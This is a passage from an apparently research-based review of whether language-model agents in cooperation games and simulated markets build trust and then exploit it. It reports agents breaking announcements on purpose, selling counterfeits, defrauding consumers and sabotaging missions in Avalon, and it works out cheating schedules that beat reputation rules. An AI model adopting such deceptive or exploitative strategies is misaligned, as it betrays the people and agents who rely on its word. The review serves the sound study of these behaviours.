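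In two of the games, agents broke their announcements most often at the start, which is the reverse of holding betrayal back. One was the Diner's Dilemma, in which five people split a restaurant bill equally. Each does better by ordering the expensive meal, since the others pay most of the extra cost, but all of them are better off if everyone orders the cheap one. In all-Claude groups, agents broke every announcement in the first round and only 6% in the second. In the other game, which was about contributing to a shared pot, GPT and Claude broke 97% to 100% of their announcements at first and about 10% or less by the end. The one clear increase came from GPT in the Volunteer's Dilemma, in which one agent must make a sacrifice or everyone loses. GPT's rate rose from 10% in the first round to more than 33% by the fifth and then stayed high, so it did not wait for the end either.

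A broken announcement is not necessarily exploitation. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama agents broke 98% of their announcements by announcing the expensive meal and ordering the cheap one, which benefited the whole group. Agents can also be honest without cooperating. In mixed groups, Claude and GPT agents always ordered the expensive meal. At first they announced the cheap one, but by the fourth round they openly announced the expensive one. Their ratings of each other rose from about 1.3 to 4 as they became honest, although everyone earned the same 2 points per round as before.

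Payoffs in groups that mixed Llama with other models provide better evidence of exploitation.

| Group in the Diner's Dilemma | Llama's average payoff | Others' average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| One Llama and four GPT agents | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| One Llama and four Claude agents | 0.02 | 2.62 |

These figures are for groups in which Llama announced first. When the others said they would order the cheap meal, Llama tended to order it too, and the others then ordered the expensive one. Llama earned even less when it announced last, after hearing all the others: 0.23 among GPT agents and −0.10 among Claude agents. Shi and colleagues conclude that Llama treated announcements as commitments, while GPT and Claude treated them as non-binding.

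The gap appeared in the first round, when no agent had a record, and lasted through all ten. GPT and Claude therefore profited from trust they had not earned. They didn't have to restore it either, because Llama, which had no way to leave the group, kept cooperating with agents that had repeatedly broken their word. With a partner this forgiving, a build-then-exploit cycle would only waste rounds on good behavior. The gap varied by game, reaching at most 0.45 in the shared-pot game and staying small in most of the others.

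### What private plans can prove

The private plans can be used to check whether an agent already intended to break its announcement. The planning prompt asked each agent what it meant to do, what it would tell the others and how it would respond to their announcements. Shi and colleagues count a broken announcement as premeditated if the agent planned one action, announced another, and then took the planned one. In the cases with the most broken announcements, such as GPT and Llama in the Diner's Dilemma, more than 90% were premeditated. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, only 4.5% of GPT's were premeditated, so when GPT broke an announcement there, it had usually announced honestly and then changed course.

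Because each agent wrote its plan before the round's announcements, a plan that matches the later action is good evidence that the agent was not just reacting to what others had said. It is weaker evidence about why the agent acted as it did. The prompt had separate questions about the intended action and the announcement, which may have suggested that the two could differ. Each agent also saw its plan again just before it acted, and may have followed it for that reason alone. Shi and colleagues caution that a written plan may not reflect the process that produced the decision.

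For build-then-exploit cycles, the main limitation is that each plan covered a single round. A plan to announce the cheap meal and order the expensive one shows an intention to deceive in that round, but it can't show that an agent cooperated in round three in order to betray someone in round six. Showing that would require a plan covering several future rounds, followed by matching moves.

### One late betrayal is not a cycle

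The game ends after the tenth round, so nobody can observe whether an agent that betrays its partner in that round would have rebuilt its reputation and betrayed its partner again. Averages for each round don't show whether it did so earlier. Gemini 3 Pro's steady 54% to 66% in the middle rounds could come from consistent cooperation in some games and consistent defection in others, or from repeated switching within each game.

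In Affonso's figures, Gemini 3 Pro defected about 83 times immediately after its partner had cooperated. It played only 61 final rounds, so at least about 22 of those defections came earlier. Some of these may have been exploitation, but the model also rarely forgave a defection, so it may have been punishing partners that had defected before. Distinguishing the two would require knowing the order of moves in each game.

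In one game that Yue and colleagues print in full, DeepSeek's model alternated between defection and cooperation (DCDCDC) while Gemini played CDDDDD. DeepSeek exploited Gemini once, in the first round, and Gemini exploited DeepSeek all three times it cooperated. DeepSeek finished with 0 points and Gemini with 8, so DeepSeek was mostly the victim, even though its moves look like the shortest possible cycle.

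One of Affonso's scripts is well suited to detecting a real cycle. Called soft majority, it cooperates as long as the other player has cooperated in more than half of the earlier rounds. It therefore responds to an accumulated reputation, whereas tit-for-tat responds only to the last move. If soft majority cooperates in the first round, an agent can earn the following totals in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma described above:

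| Plan | Agent's moves | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate throughout | CCCCCCCCCC | 30 |
| Betray in the last round | CCCCCCCCCD | 32 |
| Build, exploit and rebuild | CCDCDCDCDD | 40 |
| Build first, then exploit to the end | CCCCCDDDDD | 40 |

The cycle earns 8 points more than a single betrayal in the last round, because one cooperative move after each defection keeps the agent's record just above half. Saving all five defections for the second half earns the same 40 points with the same five cooperative moves, so total score and average cooperation rate can't distinguish the two plans. Affonso reports average cooperation against each script but not the order of moves. Other researchers could look for the pattern in the public round-by-round choices, but each of the nine models that played only against scripts faced soft majority just once in each version of the prisoner's dilemma.

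## What do language-model agents do when others can pick, drop and report on them?

Language-model agents mostly cooperate when they can judge one another, share their judgments and cut ties. Cooperation usually rises when they have these options, and in one set of experiments it went from below 20% to above 80%. None of the experiments below shows an agent that builds a reputation, exploits it and builds it again. But most of them measure average cooperation across a whole population, and a few agents could cheat carefully without noticeably changing that average. The clearest case of agents building trust to exploit it later comes from a game whose rules required some agents to deceive.

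### How agents form and spread reputations

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* describes RepuNet, a system in which agents track reputations, gossip and choose their own links. Twenty agents running on GPT-4o mini began with no links to each other. The prompts described ten of them as self-interested and ready to gain at others' expense, and the other ten as altruistic.

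After two agents meet, each writes a short description of the other's conduct and gives it a score from −1 to 1. It revises both whenever the two meet again. Each agent also keeps a reputation for itself, which is how it thinks others see it. The model makes all these judgments in response to prompts, without a formula.

The agent then decides whether to gossip about its partner, and with whom. The listener summarises the gossip and rates its credibility, taking into account the gossiper's reputation and how much of the earlier gossip it found unreliable. The listener then updates its opinion of the absent agent.

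Finally, the agents revise their links. A link from one agent to another means that the first is willing to play with the second again. After a meeting, an agent can add, keep or cut its link to the other agent. Bad gossip can also lead it to cut a link, but good gossip can't lead it to add one to an agent it has never met.

### Cooperation with and without reputations

The researchers tried the system in three scenarios. One was a prisoner's dilemma in which defecting on a cooperator earned 5 points instead of 3. In another, residents of a hot region decided whether to join a voluntary scheme to save electricity, and could change their minds every five rounds of conversation.

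The third was a version of the trust game. The trustee first proposed how to divide the proceeds, and the investor accepted or refused. The investment then doubled, and the trustee either kept to the agreed division or broke it. If an investor hands over 5 units on a promise of 6 in return, the trustee gains 4 by keeping the promise and 10 by breaking it.

The table shows average cooperation over the last five rounds, across five runs of each version.

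| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Electricity scheme | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputation | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Reputations accounted for most of the difference. Agents without them still formed links, so partner choice alone was not enough to sustain cooperation. Gossip added only a few points, perhaps because the agents rarely used it to warn each other; in the electricity scenario, about 90% of it was positive. Two other models, Qwen3 Plus and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave similar results in the prisoner's dilemma. Both cooperated 95% of the time with RepuNet, but without it Qwen3 Plus cooperated 10% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 25%.

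Reputation also seems to have affected whom agents chose as partners, since the well-regarded agents clustered together and left the others at the edge of the network. The evidence is a set of network snapshots from one run of each scenario, and the researchers do not report how many partners an agent gained or lost for a given change in its score.

### Could anyone have exploited a good name?

The ten self-interested agents were the most likely to cheat, but by the end they must have cooperated most of the time. The overall cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma was 93%. If all twenty agents played equally often, the ten altruists could account for at most 50 of those percentage points, so the self-interested agents must have cooperated in at least 86% of their own moves. The same calculation gives at least 96% in the investment game. The true figures could be somewhat lower if isolated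 defectors played fewer games than everyone else.

Build-then-exploit cycles could still occur at a 93% cooperation rate. The 7% of moves that were defections could have come from one or two agents that nearly always defected, or from seven agents that each cooperated four times, defected once and started again, much as Bob the miller did.

The researchers also found that agents who cooperated more over the last ten rounds had better reputations. But an agent that defects every fifth round could fit the same pattern, because it cooperates 80% of the time and could therefore have a fairly good reputation. The researchers don't report each agent's reputation just before each move, which they would need to detect defection timed to reputation.

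Such an agent would have had some advantages in RepuNet. It could have used its record of its own reputation to judge when others trusted it. Reputations were also private opinions rather than one public score, so a betrayal would have directly damaged the agent's standing only with the victim and anyone the victim told.

### Dropping partners for their last move

In RepuNet, an agent's reputation grows out of many encounters, but in *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026), agents knew only what another agent had done in the last round. Eight agents played 16 rounds on a network. In each round, an agent could pay 5 cents per neighbor to give each neighbor 10 cents, or pay nothing. Agents then considered whether to drop a neighbor or add a new one.

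A link between two cooperators earns each a net 5 cents per round. An agent with five neighbors saves 25 cents by defecting once. If it loses one such link as a result, the loss cancels the saving after five rounds without a replacement. Since one cooperative move also repairs the agent's record completely, occasional cheating could easily have been profitable.

The agents had little information for timing a build-then-exploit cycle. The prompts gave each one its budget and its neighbors' last actions, but apparently not its own last action. Like many of the reinforcement learners described earlier, they could not see their own standing. They also didn't know how many rounds the game would last.

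Cooperation depended heavily on the model. In groups that mixed four small, freely available models, Mistral cooperated at least 94% of the time and Phi-3 between 28% and 37%. Agents also cooperated more when told to maximise their own wealth (89% of the time) than under a neutral prompt (65%), which suggests that agents given the neutral prompt were not carefully calculating their self-interest.

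The evidence that defectors lost partners is indirect. In single-model groups, the number of links tended to grow among cooperative models and shrink among less cooperative ones such as Gemma 3. For the mixed groups, where defectors and cooperators competed for the same partners, Fardnia and colleagues give only the average number of links, not the number for each model. In one of their three networks, agents also had little choice of partners, because they started with an average of 6.25 links out of a possible seven. Fardnia and colleagues report network growth by round but cooperation only as an average for each model, so an agent that alternated between cooperation and defection would look the same as one that chose at random.

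### Records without partner choice

Reputation can also sustain cooperation without partner choice, if agents treat a partner according to its record. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared reputation with other ways of sustaining cooperation. In the reputation games, they assigned partners at random, and agents could not refuse them. They used six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, and told each to maximise its own points.

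The models played four games under several sets of rules:

- With repetition, the same players met in every round and saw what had happened in the last three.
- With reputation, players met new partners each round and saw the partners' last three rounds. A fuller version also showed what those partners' earlier partners had done.
- With mediation, players could let a third party choose for them according to published rules.
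- With contracts, players could agree to pay each other depending on what they did.

The scores below run from 0, the payoff if everyone defects, to 1, the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column is the published average over all four games. The other two columns put published points on the same scale, one for the prisoner's dilemma and one for a trust game in which both players move at once.

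| Rules | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust game | All four games |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round, no added rules | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Reputation | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Reputation did worst of the four, and it did even worse with the fuller record. In theory the extra information should help, because it lets a player tell whether a partner defected in the past to punish a cheat or to exploit a cooperator. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models may not handle long histories well.

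These scores are far below the cooperation rates with RepuNet, but partner choice may not be the reason, because half of RepuNet's agents had altruistic prompts and the models and games also differed. Still, random matching prevents an agent from leaving a known defector. The agent can only cooperate and risk being exploited, or defect as well, and a later partner who sees that defection may hold it against the agent.

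### What a good record bought

A build-then-exploit cycle makes sense only if a good reputation brings better treatment. In *CoopEval*'s reputation games, the models defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round, so avoiding a bad record helped. But they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history, so a good record appeared to be worse than none. However, blank histories occurred only in the first round, and cooperation may have fallen afterwards for other reasons.

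The trust game did give trustees a reason to cheat and then repair their record. If the investor trusts and the trustee shares, each gets 10 points. A trustee that keeps everything gets 20. If investors then refuse to trust it, it can repair its record by choosing to share anyway, which earns it 2 points for that round. Against investors who look only at the last round, a trustee that alternates between cheating and sharing averages 11 points per round, compared with 10 for always sharing. If investors refuse to trust it for as long as the betrayal is among the three rounds they can see, its average drops to 6.5. A longer memory therefore removes the incentive to cheat, provided that investors use it.

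Tewolde and colleagues report cooperation by the partner's last action, not by the agent's own record, so their results don't show whether any trustee tried to build a reputation and then exploit it. They also had GPT-5.2 sort the models' written reasoning into 15 kinds of justification. One was wanting to influence how others would behave later, but none was intending to exploit an established reputation.

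After each round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing. In further tests of the prisoner's dilemma, reputation tended to work better when the chance of another round was lower, even though a shorter expected game gives an agent less reason to protect its reputation. Yue and colleagues also found that expected game length had effects that incentives did not explain.

### Gossip about donors

Experiments with the donation game remove partner choice but add public reports. A donor can give up an amount $c$ so that a recipient gains a larger amount $b$. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the recipient then posts a public message about the donor in one of five tones expressing different degrees of approval. The program pairs agents at random, makes them alternate between giving and receiving, and never pairs the same two twice. Recipients therefore can't return the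 favor directly, and giving benefits a donor only if other agents hear about it.

In an endless game, an agent that gives now pays $c$ and can expect $b$ in the next round. With $\gamma$ again as the weight on the next round's reward, giving is worthwhile when

$$\gamma b \ge c, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \gamma \ge \frac{c}{b}.$$

Zhu and colleagues prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium under this condition, but so is universal defection. If the agents know which round is last, backward induction rules out cooperation even if everyone sees every action.

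If donors look only at a recipient's last turn as a donor, a build-then-exploit cycle gains nothing, because each refusal saves $c$ but forfeits the next $b$. If donors instead read the gossip more forgivingly and helped anyone who gave on at least three of its last four turns, an agent could refuse every fourth time, saving $c$ on those turns, and still receive help every time. It would resemble the sellers in Pei's model who could cheat every fourth buyer without losing the rest.

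Zhu and colleagues report that, across eight models, gossip improved cooperation and communities of agents identified persistent defectors and gradually stopped helping them. The agents ostracized defectors by withholding donations, since the program still assigned the partners. But persistent defectors are the easiest cheats to catch, so Kerr and Cohen's warning about tests on simple cheats applies here too.

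The earlier *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) ran a donor game over successive generations of agents. Tewolde and colleagues point out that it tested each model only against copies of itself and gave agents only last-round information about their partner and the partner's earlier partners. Zhu and colleagues object that the game had a fixed length, so cooperation was not an equilibrium. Selfish players with perfect foresight would therefore have donated nothing.

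### Do stronger reasoners cooperate less?

In single-round tests by Tewolde and colleagues, the recent models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned before answering. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. These results suggest a split between GPT-4o and the recent models, whereas some earlier studies they cite found that models with stronger reasoning cooperate less.

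Zhu and colleagues found that reasoning models responded more closely to incentives than ordinary chat models did. The reasoning models cooperated when a good reputation could bring later rewards and held back when it could not, while the chat models often cooperated even when it did not benefit them. Responding to incentives should make an agent a good partner when honesty earns the most reward, but it may also make the agent more likely to find a build-then-exploit cycle when the cycle earns more.

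### Well-regarded players in a game of deception

Avalon is a party game in which some players must deceive the others to win. In the five-player version, two players secretly belong to the evil team. For each mission, a leader proposes which players will go, and everyone votes on the proposal. The chosen players then secretly support or sabotage the mission, and a single sabotage makes it fail. The good team needs three successes out of five missions. The evil team wins if three missions fail, or if, after the third success, it correctly names Merlin, a good player who knows who is evil.

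In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) ran 188 games with GPT-5.1. In one series, the same five agents played 50 games in a row, with new roles each time. After each game, they learned everyone's role and wrote notes about each other, which they carried into later games.

Ellawela measured reputation by counting words such as "trustworthy" and "reliable" in the notes from the first 20 games. Over the next 30 games, the two most praised players received 150 places on approved teams, 46% more than the 103 received by the two least praised. The difference was 38% without the places that leaders gave themselves. Reputation was associated with being chosen, but the comparison covers only four players in a single series. All the agents ran on the same model and kept the same names throughout, so a preference for certain names could have led to both the praise and the team places.

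These figures don't show whether evil players benefited from honest play in earlier games, because they combine games where the well-regarded players were good with games where they were evil. Each player should have been evil in about 12 of the last 30 games. Comparing how often well-regarded and poorly regarded players were picked when they were evil would give a rough answer.

A good reputation from earlier games may not have helped deceivers much. Every agent knew that the roles changed, and in game 35 one warned that "anchoring off past games can be a trap." Ellawela also ran 60 games with memory and 60 without, with five to ten players. Evil won 40 with memory and 48 without. If reputation had helped deceivers a lot, memory should have increased their wins. But the difference could be due to chance, and memory may also have helped good players recognise how each opponent behaved when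 lying.

Even if the benefit were real, the players had not set out to build a reputation for later use. The program assigned roles at random, and good players had to support every mission.

### Early trust and later sabotage

Within a single game, some evil players supported early missions, which made them look loyal, and then sabotaged later ones. In games that varied how long the model reasoned, this happened in none of six games at low reasoning effort, five of six at medium effort and four of six at high effort. Ellawela compares the combined rate for medium and high effort, 75%, with 36% in 76 other low-effort games. Including all the low-effort games lowers the 36% to 33% (27 of 82). The gap is large, but only 12 games used medium or high effort.

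Evil players can also support early missions to avoid suspicion, because the first team has only two members and a failed mission immediately puts both under suspicion. The researchers also told evil players, when it was their turn to speak, to deceive the others while appearing trustworthy. The results therefore show that GPT-5.1 can delay a betrayal when its role calls for one, but they don't show that it would do so if told only to earn points.

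A five-mission game is just long enough for an evil player to sabotage a mission, rebuild trust and still win. For example, it could support the first and third missions and sabotage the second, fourth and fifth. The published counts cover early support but not what each player did after its first sabotage, so they don't show whether evil players rebuilt trust or switched only once from support to sabotage.

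A deceiver that kept its role across many games would have more chances to build and exploit trust. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) introduces such a setting, where agents carry trust scores from one negotiation to the next and try to tell a covert adversary from cooperative parties. One of its three scoring methods adapts the Beta Reputation System, which Kerr and Cohen's value-imbalance sellers beat. A covert adversary could try the same strategy, behaving well in minor negotiations and deceiving in an important one.

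## Do language-model sellers exploit the ratings they have earned?

Some language-model sellers cheat buyers without being told to, but none of the experiments below shows a seller that cheats more as its ratings improve and then rebuilds them to cheat again. In the study closest to this question, Lei and colleagues simulated a market and concluded that language-model agents exploit the weaknesses of reputation systems on their own. However, much of their evidence comes from answers to hypothetical questions, and good ratings in their market brought no extra sales. In other markets a good reputation was worth money, but sellers mostly cheated at a steady rate regardless of their reputation.

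### A market with ratings and a known end

In Lei and colleagues' market, TruthMarketTwin, ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. The researchers ran each version five times. The prompt told sellers to maximise their total profit. A high-quality item cost $4 to make and a low-quality one $2. The platform fixed the price at $8 for items advertised as high quality and $3 for items advertised as low quality, and sellers could advertise either kind as the other.

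| True quality | Advertised quality | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | $4 | $4 |
| Low | Low | $1 | $1 |
| Low | High | $6 | −$4 |
| High | Low | −$1 | $9 |

Each seller could spend $18 per round on production. That paid for four high-quality items, which earned $16 if sold honestly, or nine low-quality ones, which earned $54 if passed off as high quality. Buyers discovered the true quality after buying and left a good or bad rating, which became public after a delay. From a certain round on, a seller could also wipe its record.

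Unlike most of the agents in earlier sections, these sellers had the information needed for a build-then-exploit cycle. In every round they saw their own ratings, the round number, the total number of rounds and a summary of their past results. They could therefore have timed their cheating to their reputation, the end of the game, or both.

### What the sellers said they would do

Lei and colleagues interviewed every seller in every round about five ways to exploit a rating system, adapted from the cheating that Kerr and Cohen simulated. Each question had an exploitative answer and a compliant one. The sellers kept no memory of the interviews, so the questions could not influence their later behavior. Five runs produced 500 answers to each question.

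| Question | Exploitative answer | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Exit | Sell low quality in an imagined final round | 100% |
| Re-entry | Wipe a record full of bad reviews and start again | 63.4% |
| Initial window | Sell low quality while buyers know nothing about the seller | 43.4% |
| Value imbalance | Cut prices to gain a high reputation quickly, perhaps to use it later | 23.2% |
| Reputation lag | Act dishonestly until the bad ratings appear | 16.2% |

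The 100% figure reflects what sellers said they would do in a hypothetical situation. For the exit question, they had to imagine that the market was about to close and their reputation would be deleted, and say whether they would switch to low quality to maximise profit or remain honest. They gave the same answer in round two as in round ten. The answers show that GPT-4o can see why a selfish seller would cheat in a last round, but not that these sellers did so.

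The other questions have similar problems. Every seller received a re-entry question saying that it had collected many bad reviews through fraud, whether or not it had. The wording may also have affected the ranking. Sellers chose the exploitative answer least often on the reputation-lag question, the only one where that answer included the word "dishonestly".

Value imbalance comes closest to the build-then-exploit cycle, because the seller gives up profit now to gain a reputation that might be useful later. But honest shops also cut prices to attract their first customers, and these sellers could not set prices. The closest they could come was to sell a high-quality item as low quality, at a loss of $1. Lei and colleagues published a full breakdown of sales for the runs described next, and it includes no sales of this kind.

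### Ratings that changed no sale

Buyers bought every item that sellers listed. They had $600 to spend in each round, while the sellers offered about 36 items, which would have cost less than $290 in total even at the high-quality price. A seller with terrible ratings therefore sold everything it made, at the same price as a seller with perfect ones. In the worked model from earlier in this report, a better reputation brought more partners, but here it increased neither sales nor prices, so building one could not increase a seller's profit.

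Lei and colleagues acknowledge this and prove that, when everything sells, a selfish seller should cheat on every item in every round, so theory predicts neither a cycle nor a late rise in cheating. Ratings could have mattered only if nearly every seller had cheated at full capacity, because the goods would then have cost $720 per round, more than the buyers had.

The sellers fell far short of that. Together they earned $1,234 per run, less than the $1,600 they would have made by spending their budgets on high-quality goods and selling them honestly. The reason is unclear. GPT-4o may be somewhat reluctant to cheat, or the sellers may have wrongly believed that their ratings mattered. The prompt encouraged that belief with its warning that a higher rating might attract more buyers and that buyers might not be able to afford everything. A seller that noticed how easily its goods sold could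 have worked out that the warning did not apply.

Perfectly rational buyers would not have made the test better, because they would have foreseen the cheating and refused anything advertised as high quality, leaving sellers no trust to exploit.

### What the sellers did, round by round

In the market with ratings alone, the sellers made an average of 48.2 low-quality items in the first round across the five runs, and only 10 to 13 in each round after that. About a third of all low-quality goods therefore appeared before anyone had a rating. A seller building a reputation to exploit it would make few low-quality items at first and more later.

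These counts include low-quality goods that sellers advertised honestly. The sellers passed off 45.8 low-quality items as high quality over a whole run, so at least a few of the 48.2 low-quality items in the first round must have been advertised honestly. The published counts do not show how the misrepresented items were spread over the rounds, so anywhere from none to nearly all of them could have come in the first round.

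The written reasoning seems to point to the end of the game instead, but it doesn't show that more sellers cheated then. Lei and colleagues sorted it by topic and found that, among decisions to sell counterfeits, deceptive themes were rare in the early rounds and rose sharply in rounds eight to ten. Sellers who cheated late therefore explained their cheating more openly as deception. Low-quality production stayed flat, so any late increase in counterfeits must have come from sellers relabelling goods they would otherwise have sold honestly.

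The sellers' answers to the exit question match their conduct less well. High-quality production never fell below an average of 13 items per round, and each seller could afford to make only four. So on average, more than three of the ten sellers were still making high-quality goods in the last round, although every seller interviewed had said it would switch to low quality. The comparison is imperfect because the interview results are reported with a much higher count of counterfeits, 131.6 per run, and Lei and colleagues do not explain the difference.

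The evidence still shows that GPT-4o sellers sometimes cheated without instructions, and that they reasoned about cheating more openly late in the game. Their reasoning also fits part of a cycle, since its most common themes were rebuilding after bad ratings and limiting damage to their reputation. Together with the burst of low-quality goods in round one, this suggests that some sellers cheated first and tried to recover afterwards. In a full cycle, the same seller would cheat again once its ratings had improved, but averages over ten sellers cannot show whether that happened.

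Sellers also wiped their records 10.6 times per run. The prompt allowed one action per round, so a seller that reset its record apparently gave up that round's sales, even though sellers with clean records sold no more goods than those with bad ones. These resets are the best sign that at least some sellers believed their ratings were valuable.

### When sellers stake money on their claims

In another version, sellers could back a claim with a warrant, a deposit they lost if a buyer proved the claim false. The deposit for a high-quality claim was $8, and a challenge cost the buyer $1. A seller who cheated and lost the deposit lost $2 overall. If buyers challenge a share $p$ of false claims, cheating under a warrant earns an average of $6-8p$ dollars, which is less than the $4 earned by selling honestly when $p$ is above one quarter.

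Counterfeits fell from 45.8 to 14.0 per run when warrants were available. Sellers' total profit rose from $1,234 to $1,625, and buyers' total gain rose from $776 to $1,485.

The incentives alone do not explain this improvement. Warrants were optional and everything sold even without them, so a calculating seller would have cheated without a warrant and kept the full $6. The sellers who still cheated may have done this. Their 14.0 counterfeits earned $84, exactly $6 each, so none of them lost a deposit, unless the published profits leave deposits out. The prompt may also explain part of the improvement, because it covered honest and misleading advertising only in the warrant version.

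A warrant could help against build-then-exploit cycles because the penalty comes in the same round as the false claim. The penalty does not depend on the seller's ratings or on how many rounds remain, so cheating under a warrant does not become more attractive when the seller has a good reputation or the last round is near.

Lei and colleagues then opened a channel where sellers could talk to one another and posted bad news there, such as higher platform fees or an urgent loan payment, expecting the pressure to encourage cheating.

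| Bad news in the sellers' channel | Counterfeits with ratings only | Counterfeits with warrants available |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Higher platform fees | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Price war | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Loan payment due | 9.6 | 1.0 |

With ratings alone, the sellers under pressure cheated far less than those without it. Either the open channel or the messages may have caused this, since the two came together. Counting the interview runs, the number of counterfeits in the ratings-only market ranged from about 7 to 132 per run, and that spread is larger than the drop attributed to warrants. With only one model and five runs of each version, the figure of 45.8 is a poor estimate of how often language-model sellers cheat in general.

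### Human buyers and a scripted cycle

TruthMarketTwin grew out of an experiment with human buyers. *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI* (Mehta, Nichols and colleagues, 2025) studied 250 people over about 5,000 rounds of advertised sales. According to Lei and colleagues, the sellers were language models that began advertising deceptively when only ratings restrained them, and staked claims reduced the deception.

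Ratings seem to have had commercial value with human buyers. *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025), a working paper by the same team, covers a market with 250 users and 5,208 rounds. Reputation signals increased sales, and warrants increased them nearly twice as much (regression coefficients of 0.16 and 0.31). Warrants also brought forward a product's first sale by nearly half the length of the experiment. A seller in such a market could have gained by building a good reputation and then exploiting it. However, the main results measure whether sellers deceived buyers and how much they sold, not whether deception became more likely as a seller's ratings rose.

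An early version of the market included a build-then-exploit cycle that its designers had scripted. The undated slides *Improving the Governance of Digital Platforms with Interactive Marketplace Experiments*, which give Mehta's contact address, describe 50 people buying from seven scripted sellers in five-round games. One seller, the Politician, sold honestly until it had made two sales, switched to low quality until somebody bought, and then returned to honest selling. Another, the Honest Opportunist, cheated only in the last round.

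According to the slides, "Politicians win by mining reputation periodically". A seller that switched to cheating after a single honest sale ended up with poor ratings, so the Politician may have benefited from behaving well for longer. These were early results, and five rounds allow little more than one cycle. They suggest that people can be fooled by this pattern but, like Kerr and Cohen's simulations, they are not evidence that a language model would choose it.

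### Experts who cheat from the start

A car owner often cannot tell whether a repair was necessary, even afterwards. Economists call such services credence goods. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) used GPT-5.1 to simulate a market for them. The expert sellers in this market could lose their customers, unlike the sellers in TruthMarketTwin.

Four experts posted their prices, and each of four consumers chose an expert or stayed out of the market and received 1.6. Each consumer had a big or a small problem, with equal probability, and did not know which. Solving the problem was worth 10 to the consumer. A large treatment solved either problem and cost the expert 6, while a small one solved only the small problem and cost 2. An expert could cheat by giving the small treatment for a big problem (under-treatment), by charging the price of the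 large treatment for the small one (overcharging), or by giving the large treatment for a small problem.

Everyone knew the game would last 16 rounds. In half of the markets, experts kept the same names throughout, so a consumer could remember who had failed to solve its problem. In the others, the program shuffled the names every round. There were no public ratings, so consumers couldn't see an expert's reputation with other consumers. Erlei and Meub ran 15 markets in each condition and compared the results with those of people in a 2011 laboratory experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter.

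| Experts | Under-treatment, names shuffled | Under-treatment, names fixed | Overcharging, names shuffled | Overcharging, names fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | 99.8% | 86.7% | 61.5% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, told to maximise its own payoff | 100% | 100% | 99.4% | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.1, told to care only about fairness | 1.7% | 4.6% | 3.8% | 20.6% |
| People | 73% | 64% | 79% | 62% |

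Among people, fixed names reduced both kinds of fraud. GPT-5.1 experts with no stated goal under-treated less when consumers could identify them, but they overcharged more by the measure in the table. A separate regression on these experts' intended actions shows overcharging falling by about two percentage points, so it is unclear whether identification raised or lowered overcharging.

The selfish experts under-treated virtually every big problem, so they had no honest phase in which to build trust and then exploit it. The experts with no stated goal were honest about big problems in roughly one case in eight when their names were fixed. Those cases could include an occasional attempt to win trust, but they are too few for long periods of good conduct.

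Fraud also changed little over the 16 rounds. With fixed names, the intention to under-treat rose by about 0.36 percentage points per round among the experts with no stated goal, or roughly five points over the game. It did not change significantly among the selfish experts. A straight-line estimate cannot distinguish a gradual rise from a jump in the last few rounds, but these experts were already rarely honest, so any late jump would have been small.

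The experts also had little reason to build trust, because consumers chose mainly by price. Competition pushed the price of the large treatment down to between 4 and 6, so an expert that treated a big problem honestly could at best break even. Consumers still kept coming back. In markets with selfish experts and fixed names, they earned a total of $55 over the game, but would have earned $102 by staying out.

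The effect of reputation on consumers' welfare was just as inconsistent. When experts were selfish, consumers earned $55 with fixed names and $160 with shuffled names. When experts had no stated goal, consumers earned $184 with fixed names and $103 with shuffled names.

In these markets, the one-sentence goal in the experts' prompts affected their honesty far more than reputation did. Experts told to care about fairness rarely under-treated anybody, even though their prompt, like every other expert's, said they had no legal obligation to solve the consumer's problem.

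### Merchants who relapse when their reputation recovers

The experiment by Yang and colleagues comes closest to showing a build-then-exploit cycle. Their merchants wrote product listings based on real brand catalogues and could add false claims, such as calling a product waterproof when it was not. When language models played the buyers, they chose a listing with invented features over an honest listing for the same product at least 80% of the time.

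The platform in this market never learned which claims were true and saw only complaints, some of them mistaken. It updated each merchant's reputation $r$, on a scale from 0 to 1, by the rule

$$r \leftarrow r+\rho\,(1-r)-c\,(1+\lambda r)\,\max(0,\,D-\tau).$$

The term with $\rho$ lets reputation recover a little each round. $D$ is the complaint rate, and the platform ignores complaints up to a tolerance $\tau$ of about 7.5%. Above that, $c$ sets the penalty's base strength, and $\lambda$, about 3.6, makes it heavier for merchants with better reputations. The tolerance protected honest merchants, who kept all their sales, compared with 91% under a strong flat penalty without a tolerance.

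Merchants with better reputations sold more, so they had a reason to build and protect their reputations. The prompt included each merchant's current reputation, an instruction to maximise long-run sales, and the fact that sales depended on reputation. It did not mention that false claims would damage reputation. The merchants played six rounds, but the prompt mentioned only "several rounds", so they could not plan their cheating around a known final round.

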